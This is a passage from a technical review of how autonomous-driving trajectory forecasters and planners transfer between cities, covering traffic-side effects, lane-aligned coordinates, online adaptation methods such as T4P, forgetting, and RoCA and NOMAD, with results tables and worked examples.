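Left-hand traffic can't fully explain why models transfer poorly between Singapore and other cities. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore-trained model's poor average to it, and Karnchanachari and colleagues give the same reason for a Las Vegas-trained planner's poor scores in Singapore. But the Boston-trained AutoBot does worse in Pittsburgh (4.1), where traffic keeps right as in Boston, than in Singapore (3.4). Pittsburgh is also slightly harder for local models, but that doesn't account for the whole difference, because the transfer gap is larger there too (1.7 against 1.3).

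The table allows a rough estimate of how much a change in traffic side might worsen forecasts. In both Boston and Pittsburgh, the Singapore-trained model scores 0.8 worse than the model trained in the other American city. That gap also reflects other differences between Singapore and the two American cities, such as road layout, so traffic side alone probably adds less.

Cities where traffic drives on the same side of the road can differ by more than this. The gap is 1.7 from Boston to Pittsburgh but 0.5 from Pittsburgh to Boston. Perhaps Pittsburgh's recordings contain most of what happens in Boston, but not the reverse. Waymo's data similarly cover nuScenes better than nuScenes covers Waymo. Pittsburgh's custom of turning left ahead of oncoming traffic would fit this explanation, but the city scores don't separate turns from other driving.

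Differences in driving side cause some recognizable errors. *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) shows forecasts that put a car on the wrong side of the road. It attributes these errors to training data that mixed left- and right-hand traffic, which the model couldn't distinguish.

Mirroring the map is an obvious correction, since it turns a left-driving city into a right-driving one. Wang and colleagues tried this with their nuPlan driving policies, which control simulated cars instead of forecasting the motion of real ones. The table shows how often the cars reached their goals.

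| Trained in | Tested in | Original map | Mirrored map | Policy trained in the test city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Singapore | 42.3% | 44.0% | 55.5% |
| Singapore | Boston | 36.7% | 38.2% | 55.8% |

Mirroring closed only 13% of the gap in Singapore and 8% in Boston, and it slightly lowered the score for realistic driving in both cities. Wang and colleagues conclude that road shape, lane width and traffic density matter more than which side traffic drives on. However, the test may understate the effect of traffic side on forecasts, because the policy receives its goal as an input, which a forecaster doesn't, and it also controls all the other moving cars, so they drive the same way.

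Mirroring can also make models that use camera input less accurate. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025), a steering model trained only on mirrored American images did worse on left-hand roads than one trained on the originals, partly because it misread reversed road signs. Mirrored images helped only when the model was then fine-tuned on real left-hand driving. Mirroring might work better for a forecaster, which doesn't take sign images as input. Running the American-trained AutoBots on mirrored Singapore tracks and maps, then reflecting their forecasts back, would show how much of their 1.3 to 1.4 gap comes from the change in driving side.

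### Turns, curves and straight roads

The nuPlan scores don't show which manoeuvres lose the most forecast accuracy in a new city. Turns have larger errors even when a model is trained and tested on the same dataset. MTR trained and tested on nuScenes has an error score of 2.58 for vehicles going straight and 4.85 for those turning left, so a high error for turns in a new city can't all be attributed to the change of city. Straight driving makes up 54% to 68% of the trajectories in UniTraj's three main datasets, so an average over all trajectories can hide a large loss of accuracy on turns.

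Indirect evidence suggests that forecasts lose the most accuracy on tight turns and unusual curves. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) tested forecasting models on artificially altered roads, where they usually failed in sharp turns and often predicted that cars would leave the road. The models also failed at real places that resembled the altered roads. In *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2020), every model trained in one city lost accuracy in another with more unusual roads. In one example from that paper, two models extended a car's current motion instead of following a curve.

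Forecasts can also lose accuracy on straight roads. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) divided about 45,000 Waymo scenarios by road layout. They turned each map into a graph, grouped similar graphs and held out the most distinctive groups, which mainly contained long parallel roads with few junctions. On the held-out layouts, minFDE was 37% higher for AutoBot and 8% higher for both MTR and Wayformer than on validation scenes with familiar layouts.

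A simple network that used only the car's own past movement had a 5% lower error on the held-out scenes, so those scenes weren't harder in themselves. Since these roads require little turning, Navarro and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in predicting braking and acceleration. Their experiment changes the road layout rather than the city, and they trained each model only once.

AutoBot's much larger loss is still a reason to be cautious about the nuPlan results, which include no other forecaster. MTR or Wayformer might have lost less between cities. UniTraj's cross-dataset scores don't show whether they would have, because AutoBot transferred better than MTR in some directions and worse in others.

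### Confidence scores in a new city

A planner also needs the probability of each path. Subtracting minFDE from brier-minFDE gives the average confidence penalty. A forecaster that gave all six paths equal probability would have a penalty of (1 − 1/6)² = 0.69.

In the UniTraj results, MTR models trained on another dataset always have a higher penalty than the one trained on the target dataset. On Waymo's data, the penalty is 0.35 for the model trained there, 0.64 for the one trained on Argoverse 2 and 0.66 for the one trained on nuScenes. By this measure, the transferred models' probabilities are hardly better than giving every predicted trajectory the same probability. RetroMotion's penalty on Argoverse 2 is similar, at 0.67.

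The other two forecasters show no such clear pattern. On Argoverse 2, the Wayformer trained on Waymo has a lower penalty than the one trained on Argoverse 2 itself (0.46 against 0.63). AutoBot's penalties are between 0.74 and 0.84 in all but one case, even on its own training dataset, so giving every path the same probability would lower the penalty everywhere. The exception, from nuScenes to Waymo, is 1.04, which is above the maximum of 1, so one of the two published scores must be wrong. Because AutoBot's penalty otherwise changes so little, its losses between nuPlan cities probably come almost entirely from misplaced paths.

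In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) directly tested how a forecaster's confidence transfers between Boston and Singapore. Their forecaster, SHIFT, assigns a probability to each of 415 fixed paths and learns some traffic rules before it trains on recordings. They trained it on one nuScenes city at a time and averaged the results of five runs. In the table, the true path is the fixed path closest to what the car did, and its typical probability is e^(−NLL), where NLL is the published negative log-likelihood.

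| Trained in | Tested in | ADE of the most likely path (m) | Typical probability of the true path | Average rank of the true path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore | 4.28 | 4.0% | 12.5 |
| Boston | Singapore | 4.48 | 3.1% | 16.6 |
| Boston | Boston | 4.27 | 4.1% | 12.2 |
| Singapore | Boston | 4.97 | 2.9% | 17.6 |

In Singapore, the Boston-trained model gives the true path a probability about a fifth lower than the local model does. The drop is 30% for the Singapore-trained model in Boston. The transfer gap in error is also larger in Boston (0.70 m) than in Singapore (0.20 m), whereas AutoBot's gaps between the same cities in nuPlan were equal. SHIFT's gaps may differ because nuScenes has fewer scenes from Singapore than from Boston, so the Singapore-trained model had less training data.

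Confidence scores can remain reliable in a new city even when the forecaster gives the true path a lower probability. Suppose a forecaster gives its top-ranked path a probability of 80% in the city where it was trained and is right 80% of the time. If it is right only half the time in a new city, a planner can still rely on its scores if the forecaster lowers the probability to 50%, but not if it keeps giving 80%. The city comparison by Manas and colleagues measures likelihood and rank, not whether the probabilities match how often the forecasts are right. The evidence therefore shows that confidence scores often become less informative in a new city, but not that forecasters become overconfident there.

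A separate detector could warn the planner that a scene is unfamiliar. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests one on the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar scenes can differ in city, weather and time of day. A detector might do well on that test by recognizing unusual weather but still miss an unfamiliar city on a clear day.

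## Forecasting models built to transfer or to adapt while driving

The car's tracker records how road users move, so even in a new city, each forecast can be compared with what happened a few seconds later. There is no such automatic check when a detector misses a pedestrian. Some researchers use the recorded motion to update forecasters while the car is driving. Others try to make updates unnecessary by removing differences between cities from the forecaster's inputs or internal features.

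### Labels that arrive late

In their survey of motion prediction, Wang and colleagues call it somewhat artificial to assume that a new city supplies inputs but no labels, since both come from the same tracks. They consider it more realistic to assume either a small set of recorded drives from the new city or a stream of tracks that arrives as the car drives.

These labels over-represent some kinds of traffic, such as cars that stay in front of the vehicle. A forecaster that uses 2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 6 needs 8 seconds of unbroken tracking for one complete training example. An oncoming car that first appears 100 m away, with a closing speed of 20 m/s, passes after 5 seconds and provides no complete examples, while a car that stays in front provides many.

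Tracking errors also produce false labels. If the tracker confuses two cars in neighbouring lanes, the recorded path jumps sideways by a lane's width, and the forecaster's next update learns from a lane change that never happened. Tests on nuScenes largely miss this problem because its tracks are hand-labelled.

Finally, a recording shows only one of the things a driver might have done. If a forecaster gives a left turn a probability of 60% and the car goes straight, the 60% wasn't necessarily wrong. Checking it would take many similar cases, which a car may need hours to encounter.

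### Lane-aligned coordinates

The simplest way to reduce differences between cities is to describe movement relative to the lane. Frenet coordinates replace a position on the map with two numbers:

s = distance travelled along the lane's centreline

d = sideways distance from the centreline, positive on one side and negative on the other

Suppose a car drives along the centreline at 10 m/s for 3 seconds. On a straight road, it ends up 30 m ahead of where it started. On a left-hand bend with a radius of 30 m, it covers the same 30 m along an arc of 1 radian and ends up at

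forward = 30 × sin(1) = 25.2 m

left = 30 × (1 − cos(1)) = 13.8 m

The two endpoints are 14.6 m apart in ordinary coordinates, but both have lane-aligned coordinates s = 30 and d = 0. A network that has only seen straight roads can therefore correctly forecast the car on the bend. Software then converts the forecast back to map coordinates.

This removes the shape of the road but not the driver's response to it. If the driver slows to 7 m/s for the bend, the car reaches only s = 21, and the network's forecast is 9 m too far ahead.

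*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) presents Frenét+, which works with existing forecasters. Frenét+ measures how close each lane's centreline is to the car's past positions, then shifts the centreline onto the car and measures again to compare its shape with the car's past path. It uses the lane with the best combined result as the reference. Before a junction, however, several lanes may fit the past path equally well, and the car may then turn off the chosen one.

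Ye and colleagues grouped samples from the first Argoverse dataset into ten clusters by road shape. They trained forecasters on seven clusters and tested them on the other three. The forecasters used 2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 3 seconds. The table gives minADE in metres.

| Forecaster | Familiar shapes | New shapes | Familiar shapes, Frenét+ | New shapes, Frenét+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
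| HiVT | 0.764 | 0.860 | 0.776 | 0.788 |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.733 |
| WIMP | 0.751 | 0.831 | 0.760 | 0.772 |
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 | 1.969 | 0.828 | 0.998 |

On new shapes, Frenét+ lowers the error of the three neural networks by 4% to 8%. It raises their error on familiar shapes by 1% to 1.5%, which Ye and colleagues attribute to ignoring local detail. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies similar past tracks, improves far more on new shapes but does 31% worse on familiar ones. The conversion happens before the data reach the network, so the network's design doesn't need to change. The paper gives no timings.

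All ten clusters come from Pittsburgh and Miami, so the results measure transfer to new road shapes but not to new drivers. Lane-aligned coordinates probably wouldn't much reduce the braking and acceleration errors that Navarro and colleagues suspected on long parallel roads.

### Features that work in every training city

Instead of choosing stable inputs by hand, researchers can train the network to find stable features. One such objective is invariant risk minimization. An encoder turns the input into features, and a decoder h turns the features into a forecast. Wang and colleagues give the practical version of the loss, averaged over the training cities c, as

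average of [L_c(h) + λ‖∇L_c(h)‖²]

where L_c is the forecast error in city c. The gradient ∇L_c shows how strongly that city's data pull the decoder away from its current setting. It is zero if the decoder can't be improved for that city by a small change.

Suppose the decoder multiplies a cue by a weight w, and the loss is (w − 1)² in one city and (w − 3)² in another. The best compromise is w = 2, where the gradients are 2 and −2 and add a penalty of 4λ. A cue whose best weight is 2 in both cities adds no penalty. With a large enough λ, training favours the second cue and drops the first.

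A cue that varies between cities may still be useful. Following distance, for example, helps predict braking in all of them. A forecaster that ignores it may perform more evenly across cities but worse in each one than a forecaster trained there. One approach in the survey is to learn the stable features first, then add a small module for each city's specific features. This restores local cues but requires data from the new city.

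Zong, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine invariant features with a simple model of vehicle motion in *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. Their forecaster designates half of its map features as invariant and replaces the other half with random numbers. Training pushes the forecasts with and without this replacement to agree. The network also estimates how quickly a car's speed v and heading θ will change, and derives its position from

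rate of change of x = v cos θ

rate of change of y = v sin θ

These equations rule out sideways sliding. They produce draft paths, which later layers adjust to the lanes and traffic.

Zong and colleagues trained a forecaster on 35,058 scenes from Pittsburgh in nuPlan and tested it on nuScenes, using about 2 seconds of past movement to predict the next 6 seconds. Its minADE was 0.897 m, 13% lower than the 1.036 m of Wayformer, the best competitor. A forecast took 37 ms on a workstation graphics card, compared with 14 ms for Wayformer. The comparison didn't include a forecaster trained on nuScenes, so it doesn't show how much of the transfer gap remains.

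The 13% lead over Wayformer may be too optimistic, because Zong and colleagues chose the share of invariant features by its results on nuScenes, the target dataset. A share of 50% gave an error of 0.853 m, while 40% gave 0.999 m and 60% gave 0.972 m. Moving the share 10 percentage points in either direction thus raised the error by about as much as the lead itself. Pittsburgh was also the only training city, so the network could not learn which map features differ between cities. Training with random replacements may help mainly by stopping the network from relying on too many details.

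The lead over Wayformer shrank to 3% when both models trained on Waymo's data and were tested on nuPlan. Zong and colleagues used only about 49,000 scenes, a tenth of Waymo's training set, but these came from six cities. Varied training data may therefore provide much of the benefit that the special design brings when a model trains on one city, although the test set also changed.

### Updating the last layer

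Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, built a forecaster that adjusts its last layer after every observation. The layer stores an uncertainty S along with each weight w. With a single weight, a feature value Φ and an observed movement y, the update is

K = SΦ ÷ (Φ²S + noise)

new w = w + K(y − Φw)

new S = S − KΦS

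The gain K determines how far the weight moves towards the new observation. For example, a weight that represents a car's acceleration, with Φ = 1, might start at 2.0 m/s², the value fitted to Boston earlier, with S = 0.25 and noise of 0.25. If a car in Pittsburgh accelerates at 1.5 m/s², K is 0.5 and the weight falls to 1.75. S has then halved, so a second identical observation has a gain of only 1/3 and lowers the weight to 1.67. If the first observation had instead come from a busy junction, where behaviour is less predictable and the noise is 1, K would have been 0.2 and the weight would have fallen only to 1.9.

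Meta-learning prepares the network for these updates during training. The network processes source recordings in order, updates its last layer after each step, and learns features, starting weights and noise levels that help make forecasts accurate after an update. Updates use only the error one step ahead, so the forecaster doesn't have to wait 6 seconds for a label. But that error can't directly correct a mistake that appears only later, such as predicting the wrong exit at a junction.

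Ivanovic and colleagues trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto, forecasting 6 seconds of movement from the previous 2 seconds. They compared their method with fine-tuning all of Trajectron++, the forecaster it builds on. After only 200 samples of recorded target data, their method gave the true paths a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did. Switching from their method to fine-tuning after the first 100 updates worked even better. During simulated driving, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate but too slow for real-time use.

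Some of the improvement probably came from adapting to a new frame rate rather than to Palo Alto. nuScenes has two frames per second and Lyft has ten, so the unadapted forecaster predicted movements that were too large. After half a second of observations, it had adapted. Engineers could correct the difference in advance by resampling the data.

A later comparison that used the same frame rate for both datasets was less favourable to the method of Ivanovic and colleagues. In *T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), the method had a minADE of 1.462 m when transferred from nuScenes to Lyft, while an ordinary forecaster without adaptation had 1.122 m. With the method's new last layer but no updates, the error was 1.787 m, so the updates helped but did not make up for the harm done by the layer. Park and colleagues fitted the layer to a different network from the original, which may have put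 it at a disadvantage.

### Reconstructing recent traffic

The T4P method updates the whole network. Once the forecast period has passed, it trains on the recorded seconds in two ways. It compares the closest of six forecasts with the real path, and it hides parts of the scene for the network to reconstruct. It hides the past paths of some road users and the future paths of others, along with random pieces of lane. The network has to use the surrounding cars and lanes to fill in a hidden path.

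Reconstruction makes it safer to update the deeper layers. In transfer from nuScenes to Lyft, updating only the decoder gave an error of about 0.86 m with or without reconstruction. Updating every layer raised the error to 0.942 m when forecast error was the only training signal, but lowered it to 0.776 m with reconstruction.

T4P also stores a token, a list of 128 numbers, for each tracked road user. The token starts as the average for the user's class and changes as the user moves, so it can capture habits such as one driver keeping a long gap. If the tracker loses a car and gives it a new identity, the car's token resets to the class average. At the end of a scene, T4P averages the tokens in each class and starts the next scene from those averages.

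The table compares minADE in metres. The Kalman method updates only the decoder's last layer, using errors over the full forecast. INTERACTION consists of drone recordings of junctions, roundabouts and merging lanes in several countries.

| Source and target | Forecast | Source-only | Kalman update | Ivanovic and colleagues | T4P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Lyft | 6 s | 1.122 | 1.006 | 1.462 | 0.776 |
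| Waymo to Lyft | 6 s | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.977 | 0.549 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 6 s | 1.153 | 1.117 | 1.495 | 0.996 |
| nuScenes to Waymo | 3 s | 0.431 | 0.405 | 0.764 | 0.336 |
| INTERACTION to nuScenes | 3 s | 1.047 | 0.892 | 1.149 | 0.537 |
| INTERACTION to Lyft | 3 s | 1.391 | 0.746 | 1.042 | 0.391 |

T4P reduces the source-only error by 12% to 31% for 6-second forecasts and by 22% to 72% for 3-second ones. The largest gains come from INTERACTION, whose drone recordings differ most from the target data, so these gains are weak evidence of how much T4P would help between two cities recorded with the same sensors. Lyft's recordings cover only one route, and a model that keeps learning may adapt to that route in addition to local driving.

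The choice of source dataset can matter more than adaptation. On Lyft, a forecaster trained on Waymo has an error of 0.621 m without updates, while T4P trained on nuScenes has an error of 0.776 m even with adaptation. A company could use the divergence measure of Westny and colleagues to choose the source dataset, then adapt the model.

T4P also improves the most likely path, but that path remains much less accurate than the best of six. In the nuScenes-to-Lyft transfer, the most likely path's average error fell from 2.55 to 1.92 m, and the share of missed forecasts fell from 36% to 23%.

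Park and colleagues tested T4P's speed on a workstation graphics card, with new data arriving every 0.1 seconds. T4P kept up even when it updated at every opportunity, while the Kalman method ran at only 3.3 frames per second. Updating at every twentieth opportunity raised T4P's speed to 24.2 frames per second but roughly doubled its error, from 0.39 to 0.81 m. These speeds are only a rough guide to performance in a car, where the computer would also have to run perception and planning.

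### Forgetting and drift

Updating a forecasting model for new streets can make it worse on the old ones. *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on eight sites from the INTERACTION dataset in turn and retested it on the earlier sites after each step. With ordinary training, errors at the earlier sites rose.

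Worse forecasts in Boston may not matter if the car has moved to Singapore for good, but the forecaster may also forget rare situations that occur in both cities, such as an unusual merge. *H2C* (2025), which presents another method for reducing forgetting, warns that poor forecasts in forgotten situations may compromise safety.

Dual-LS, a method by Li and colleagues, mixes stored examples from earlier sites into the training data. One of its two memories gives every example the same chance of being kept. If it has room for 1,000 examples and 20,000 have arrived, a situation that occurred 20 times will have about one example left. The other memory therefore favours examples that would change the network differently from those already stored. Dual-LS reduced forgetting by up to 74%, and at the first site it needed 94% less memory than training on all the data together. Its errors on earlier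 sites still grew as training continued, but more slowly.

Drift is harder to prevent with stored examples from the source city, because the drift comes from correct labels that don't represent the new city. A car that spends half an hour in a traffic jam receives thousands of examples of slow driving. In T4P, if 40 of the 50 vehicles in a scene are queueing, the average token for the next scene mostly reflects queueing. Errors averaged over a whole dataset can hide a temporary loss of accuracy after the traffic clears.

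Researchers have proposed resets, small updates and gating to limit both problems. In the online tests by Ivanovic and colleagues, each road user has a separate last layer that starts from the same trained values. One unusual driver therefore can't affect forecasts for other road users, but the model also retains nothing about the city. Fang and colleagues adapt a whole planner during use and reset it after each scene.

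Another way to limit the damage is to change only a small part of the network. Messaoud, Cord and Alahi (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting*, train a forecaster to reconstruct hidden paths and lanes, then freeze it and adjust only a small set of additional inputs, called prompts. Reconstruction training lowered the cross-dataset brier-minFDE by 11.8%, though that figure doesn't measure how much the prompts protect against forgetting. The survey also describes a forecaster with small trainable layers for either its map or traffic input. With few target examples, adding the layers only to the input that differed most between the cities worked better than adding them to both.

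Gating allows an update only when there is evidence that the model needs one. *Meta-Continual Mobility Forecasting for Proactive Handover Prediction* (2025), which forecasts people's movements for mobile networks, smooths the latest error r into a running value s:

new s = λr + (1 − λ)s

The model updates only if s exceeds μ + γσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its recent errors. Suppose μ is 1 m, σ is 0.3 m and γ is 2, so the threshold is 1.6 m. If λ is 0.2 and s starts at 1 m, one error of 3 m raises s to 1.4 m, which is too low to trigger an update. A second 3 m error raises s to 1.72 m, which triggers an update if the threshold hasn't changed. The update also penalizes moving far from the original weights.

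This rule may fail in a new city because it calculates the normal error from the same stream of data. If a forecaster is consistently inaccurate from the first minute, its error may never exceed the threshold. Engineers could instead set the threshold from errors in the source city. A separate shift detector, such as the one in *Forecasting the Past*, could also trigger updates.

A more cautious form of gating keeps two copies of the forecaster, one frozen and one that learns. In a method the survey attributes to Hao and colleagues, the car switches to the learning copy only after that copy has been consistently more accurate than the frozen one over a set period. This limits the harm from a bad update but requires two forecasts at every step. It also assumes that the next stretch of road resembles the last one.

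Another approach, APE, chooses between a learned forecaster and a simple one that assumes constant velocity. The survey reports that this helped considerably across datasets. In Zong and colleagues' test on nuScenes, however, APE's minADE was 3.655 m, over three times Wayformer's. The comparison may be unfair, because APE was probably scored on a single path while the others were scored on the best of six. Its minFDE and brier-minFDE are identical, which is possible only if it gave its best path a probability of 1.

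### Testing a model that changes during use

Engineers can test a fixed forecaster before release, and every car will run the exact network they tested. If each car updates its own copy, the network changes after testing, and two cars may soon forecast the same situation differently. An update can also make forecasts worse on a particular street even when average performance after adaptation is good.

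*Open-World Object Motion Anticipation via Meta-Learned Semantic Adaptation* (2026) describes a network for robots that meet unfamiliar moving objects. The network adapts by taking in accumulated observations while its weights stay fixed. Fixed weights make testing easier because engineers have only one network to test, though they still need to test how it responds to different observation histories.

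Shared benchmarks for models that transfer or adapt are only beginning to appear. The survey found no official benchmark for transferring forecasting models between datasets. It also notes that studies of online adaptation measure accuracy on new data but not how much the model has forgotten. *ContinualDrive* (2026) introduces a benchmark for planning models that are updated continually.

A company could also adapt a forecaster to recorded drives from the new city, then freeze and test it before release. T4P's results suggest that this might preserve much of the benefit of adapting while driving. In four tests, T4P without tokens for individual road users achieved 49% to 84% of the full method's improvement. That part of the gain doesn't depend on stored data about particular road users, so some of it could probably come from training before release. To find out how much, researchers would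 have to adapt T4P on some of a city's streets, freeze it, and compare it on other streets with a copy that keeps adapting.

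## Planning models moved to a new city

An end-to-end planner can fail in a new city for the same reasons as detectors, mappers and forecasters. It may miss an unfamiliar vehicle, map the lanes incorrectly or mispredict what another driver will do. It may also respond in a way that suits only the source city. All these errors affect a single output, the car's planned path.

### From camera images to a planned path

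The planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) uses the first stages of SparseDrive. In SparseDrive, an encoder turns images into features, and a perception module gathers these into tokens, each a list of numbers describing one road user or one piece of the map. Later stages use the tokens to predict how traffic will move and to choose a path.

If the perception module produces no token for a delivery scooter, the planned path may run through it. Other mistakes, such as missing a parked car on a side street, have no effect. Two errors can also cancel out. If the perception module places the car ahead 2 m too close, but the planner has learned to leave 2 m less room than local drivers do, the vehicle stops in the right place. Planning error alone therefore isn't enough to identify which stage failed.

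Planners like SparseDrive learn by copying the path a human drove. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this rewards closeness to the human path without explicitly separating safe paths from unsafe ones. Paths half a metre to the left and right of the human's have the same error, even if only one of them scrapes a parked car. Their planner learns a penalty for each path the car could physically follow, and training raises the penalty for paths that collide or leave the road. On recorded real-world drives, it had a lower collision rate than SparseDrive without fine-tuning.

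### SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore

The table shows how the Boston-trained SparseDrive performed in the test by Fang and colleagues, before and after test-time adaptation.

| Test area | L2 error (m) | L2 error, adapted (m) | Collision rate (%) | Collision rate, adapted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
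| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

One-North and Queenstown have almost the same L2 error, but the collision rate is more than four times as high in One-North. Some of the increase over Boston may come from darkness, since nuScenes has more night scenes in Singapore.

The adaptation method, P²-TTA, changes only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters, those that scale and shift its internal features. After each frame, it adjusts them to reduce

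L = average entropy of the object scores + λ × (expected position − actual position)²

Entropy is highest when a detection score is 0.5 and falls as the score approaches 0 or 1, so minimising the first term pushes scores towards 0 or 1, whether or not the detections are correct. The second term compares the car's current position with the position predicted by the previous frame's plan. If the plan predicted that the car would move 5 m and it moved 4 m, the squared error is 1. P²-TTA keeps each parameter close to a running average of its earlier values and rejects any update that doesn't reduce the second term. An update takes about 18 ms on a data-centre graphics card.

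Adaptation reverses 10% to 36% of the increase in L2 error and 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions over the Boston scores. Most of this benefit seems to depend on the change of city. On unaltered nuScenes images, P²-TTA lowered the L2 error of five standard planners by 1.9% on average, compared with 5% to 15% for the Boston-trained SparseDrive in Singapore.

However, a human was driving in all these recordings, so the second term compares the plan with human driving, much as a labelled example would, but slightly later. A self-driving car follows its own plan, so its expected and actual positions would largely agree even if the plan were bad. The method is probably better suited to test drives with a human driver than to driverless operation.

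Fang and colleagues also selected Singapore scenes with strong interactions between road users, which make up less than 5% of the test data. Adaptation lowered the collision rate in these scenes from 1.15% to 0.29%. But the unadapted planner collided less often than with clear images when the researchers added fog (0.51%) or changed the brightness (0.19%). Fog is unlikely to make a planner safer, so these rates are probably based on very few collisions.

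### Comparing new scenes with stored ones

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner to rely on similarities between a new scene and a stored set of typical ones. The set has 48 groups of learned tokens for the car's own paths and 64 groups for those of other road users. Each group contains 64 tokens, and each token has a matching path from recorded human driving.

When the planner produces a token e for a new scene, RoCA picks the best-matching group and applies a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples and estimates its own uncertainty:

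predicted path = w̄ + k(e, B) K⁻¹ (W − w̄)

variance = k(e, e) − k(e, B) K⁻¹ k(B, e) + noise

B stands for the group's tokens, W for their paths and w̄ for the average path. The function k measures similarity from 0 to 1, and K contains the similarities among the group's own tokens.

Suppose a group has two tokens with almost no similarity to each other, and their paths end 10 m and 14 m ahead. If a new scene has a similarity of 0.2 to the first and 0.8 to the second, the predicted endpoint is 12 + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2 = 13.2 m. Without noise, the variance is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. If the scene has a similarity of 0.1 to each, the predicted endpoint is 12 m, the average of the two, and the variance is 0.98.

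The Gaussian process then acts as a teacher for the original planner, which learns to match the teacher's predictions, with more weight on those with lower variance. This training can use source data alone, and it adds no computation while the car is driving. In a new city, the predictions can serve as pseudo-labels for unlabelled recordings or supplement the target labels, which are the recorded paths of human drivers.

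The table gives results for SparseDrive and for VAD, another camera-based planner, both in small versions.

| Planner | Training | L2, Boston to Singapore (m) | Collisions (%) | L2, Singapore to Boston (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Source-only | 0.904 | 0.174 | 1.014 | 0.241 |
| SparseDrive | RoCA, source data only | 0.791 | 0.154 | 0.886 | 0.156 |
| SparseDrive | RoCA, unlabelled target data | 0.711 | 0.132 | 0.688 | 0.115 |
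| SparseDrive | Ordinary fine-tuning, target labels | 0.544 | 0.114 | 0.671 | 0.122 |
| SparseDrive | RoCA, target labels | 0.492 | 0.096 | 0.511 | 0.104 |
| VAD | Source-only | 1.245 | 0.430 | 1.157 | 0.224 |
| VAD | RoCA, source data only | 1.178 | 0.211 | 1.006 | 0.198 |
| VAD | RoCA, unlabelled target data | 1.025 | 0.192 | 0.951 | 0.172 |
| VAD | Ordinary fine-tuning, target labels | 1.193 | 0.263 | 1.105 | 0.190 |
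| VAD | RoCA, target labels | 0.946 | 0.178 | 0.890 | 0.169 |

Without target labels, RoCA achieves 54% of the reduction in SparseDrive's L2 error that ordinary fine-tuning with those labels achieves in Singapore, and 95% in Boston. For VAD, RoCA without labels outperforms fine-tuning with them, but fine-tuning is a weak reference there because it lowered VAD's error in Singapore by only 4%, compared with 40% for SparseDrive.

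Some of the gains from target data may come from familiar streets, a problem that the Pittsburgh hold-out experiments also raised. This doesn't affect the versions of RoCA trained only on source data, which lowered SparseDrive's L2 error by about 13% in both directions. Yasarla and colleagues scored SparseDrive differently from Fang and colleagues, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

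The variance can also help a company decide which recordings to process first. Yasarla and colleagues fine-tuned SparseDrive with RoCA on 5%, 10% or 15% of the target training data, chosen either at random or by highest variance. In Singapore, the highest-variance 10% gave an L2 error of 0.604 m, lower than the 0.633 m from a random 15%. In Boston, the highest-variance 15% gave 0.513 m, almost the same as using all the data.

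High variance identifies scenes unlike the stored ones. Variance may not reveal conditional shift, though, where a scene looks familiar but needs a different response. Choosing recordings by variance alone could leave out the examples needed to correct the model's mistakes in those scenes.

*ExpertAD* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to improve generalization through network design. It splits a planner's prediction stage into eight small networks, called experts, for tasks such as tracking road users or estimating the car's speed. For each scene, a router activates only the most relevant experts, which reduces interference between tasks. The design lowered average collision rates by up to 20%. That figure doesn't come from a new city, but Jiang and colleagues also report strong generalization in a new-city test. The experts specialize in tasks rather than places, so unlike RoCA, the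 design has no particular way to learn a city's customs from recordings made there.

### Practice on the new city's map

NOMAD, the method of Wang and colleagues that raised a Boston policy's success in Singapore from 42% to over 90%, replaces recordings with simulated practice. It works as follows:

1. Take segments of the target city's lane-level map, including the direction of traffic.
2. Place cars on each segment and give them goals, using local speed limits and traffic density. In the experiments, 3,200 segments with eight arrangements each gave 25,600 practice scenarios.
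3. Give every car a copy of a policy that learned from human driving in the source city.
4. Let the cars drive for 9 seconds. Ten times a second, each one chooses a small change in position and heading.
5. Reward each car with 1 point for reaching its goal, and take away 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
6. Update the shared policy to make successful actions more likely, and repeat.

This is self-play, because each car learns among copies of itself. The reward alone could teach strange driving. If the simulator counts a collision once, a car that hits another and still reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, more than a car that waits safely and never arrives. NOMAD therefore maximizes

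reward objective − λ × average KL(π⁰ ‖ π)

where π⁰ is the original human-trained policy, π is the new one, and KL is the divergence introduced earlier for comparing datasets. Suppose π⁰ gives braking and keeping speed a probability of 50% each. Changing these to 90% and 10% adds a divergence of 0.51, and changing them to 99% and 1% adds 1.61. The policy can depart from its Boston habits where Singapore's roads require it, but giving up an action that human drivers often choose is costly.

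Realism in Singapore also rose, from 0.679 to about 0.765. This score compares features such as speed, distance to other cars and road departures with recorded human driving. The practice therefore taught the cars to drive more like humans, not just to reach their goals quickly.

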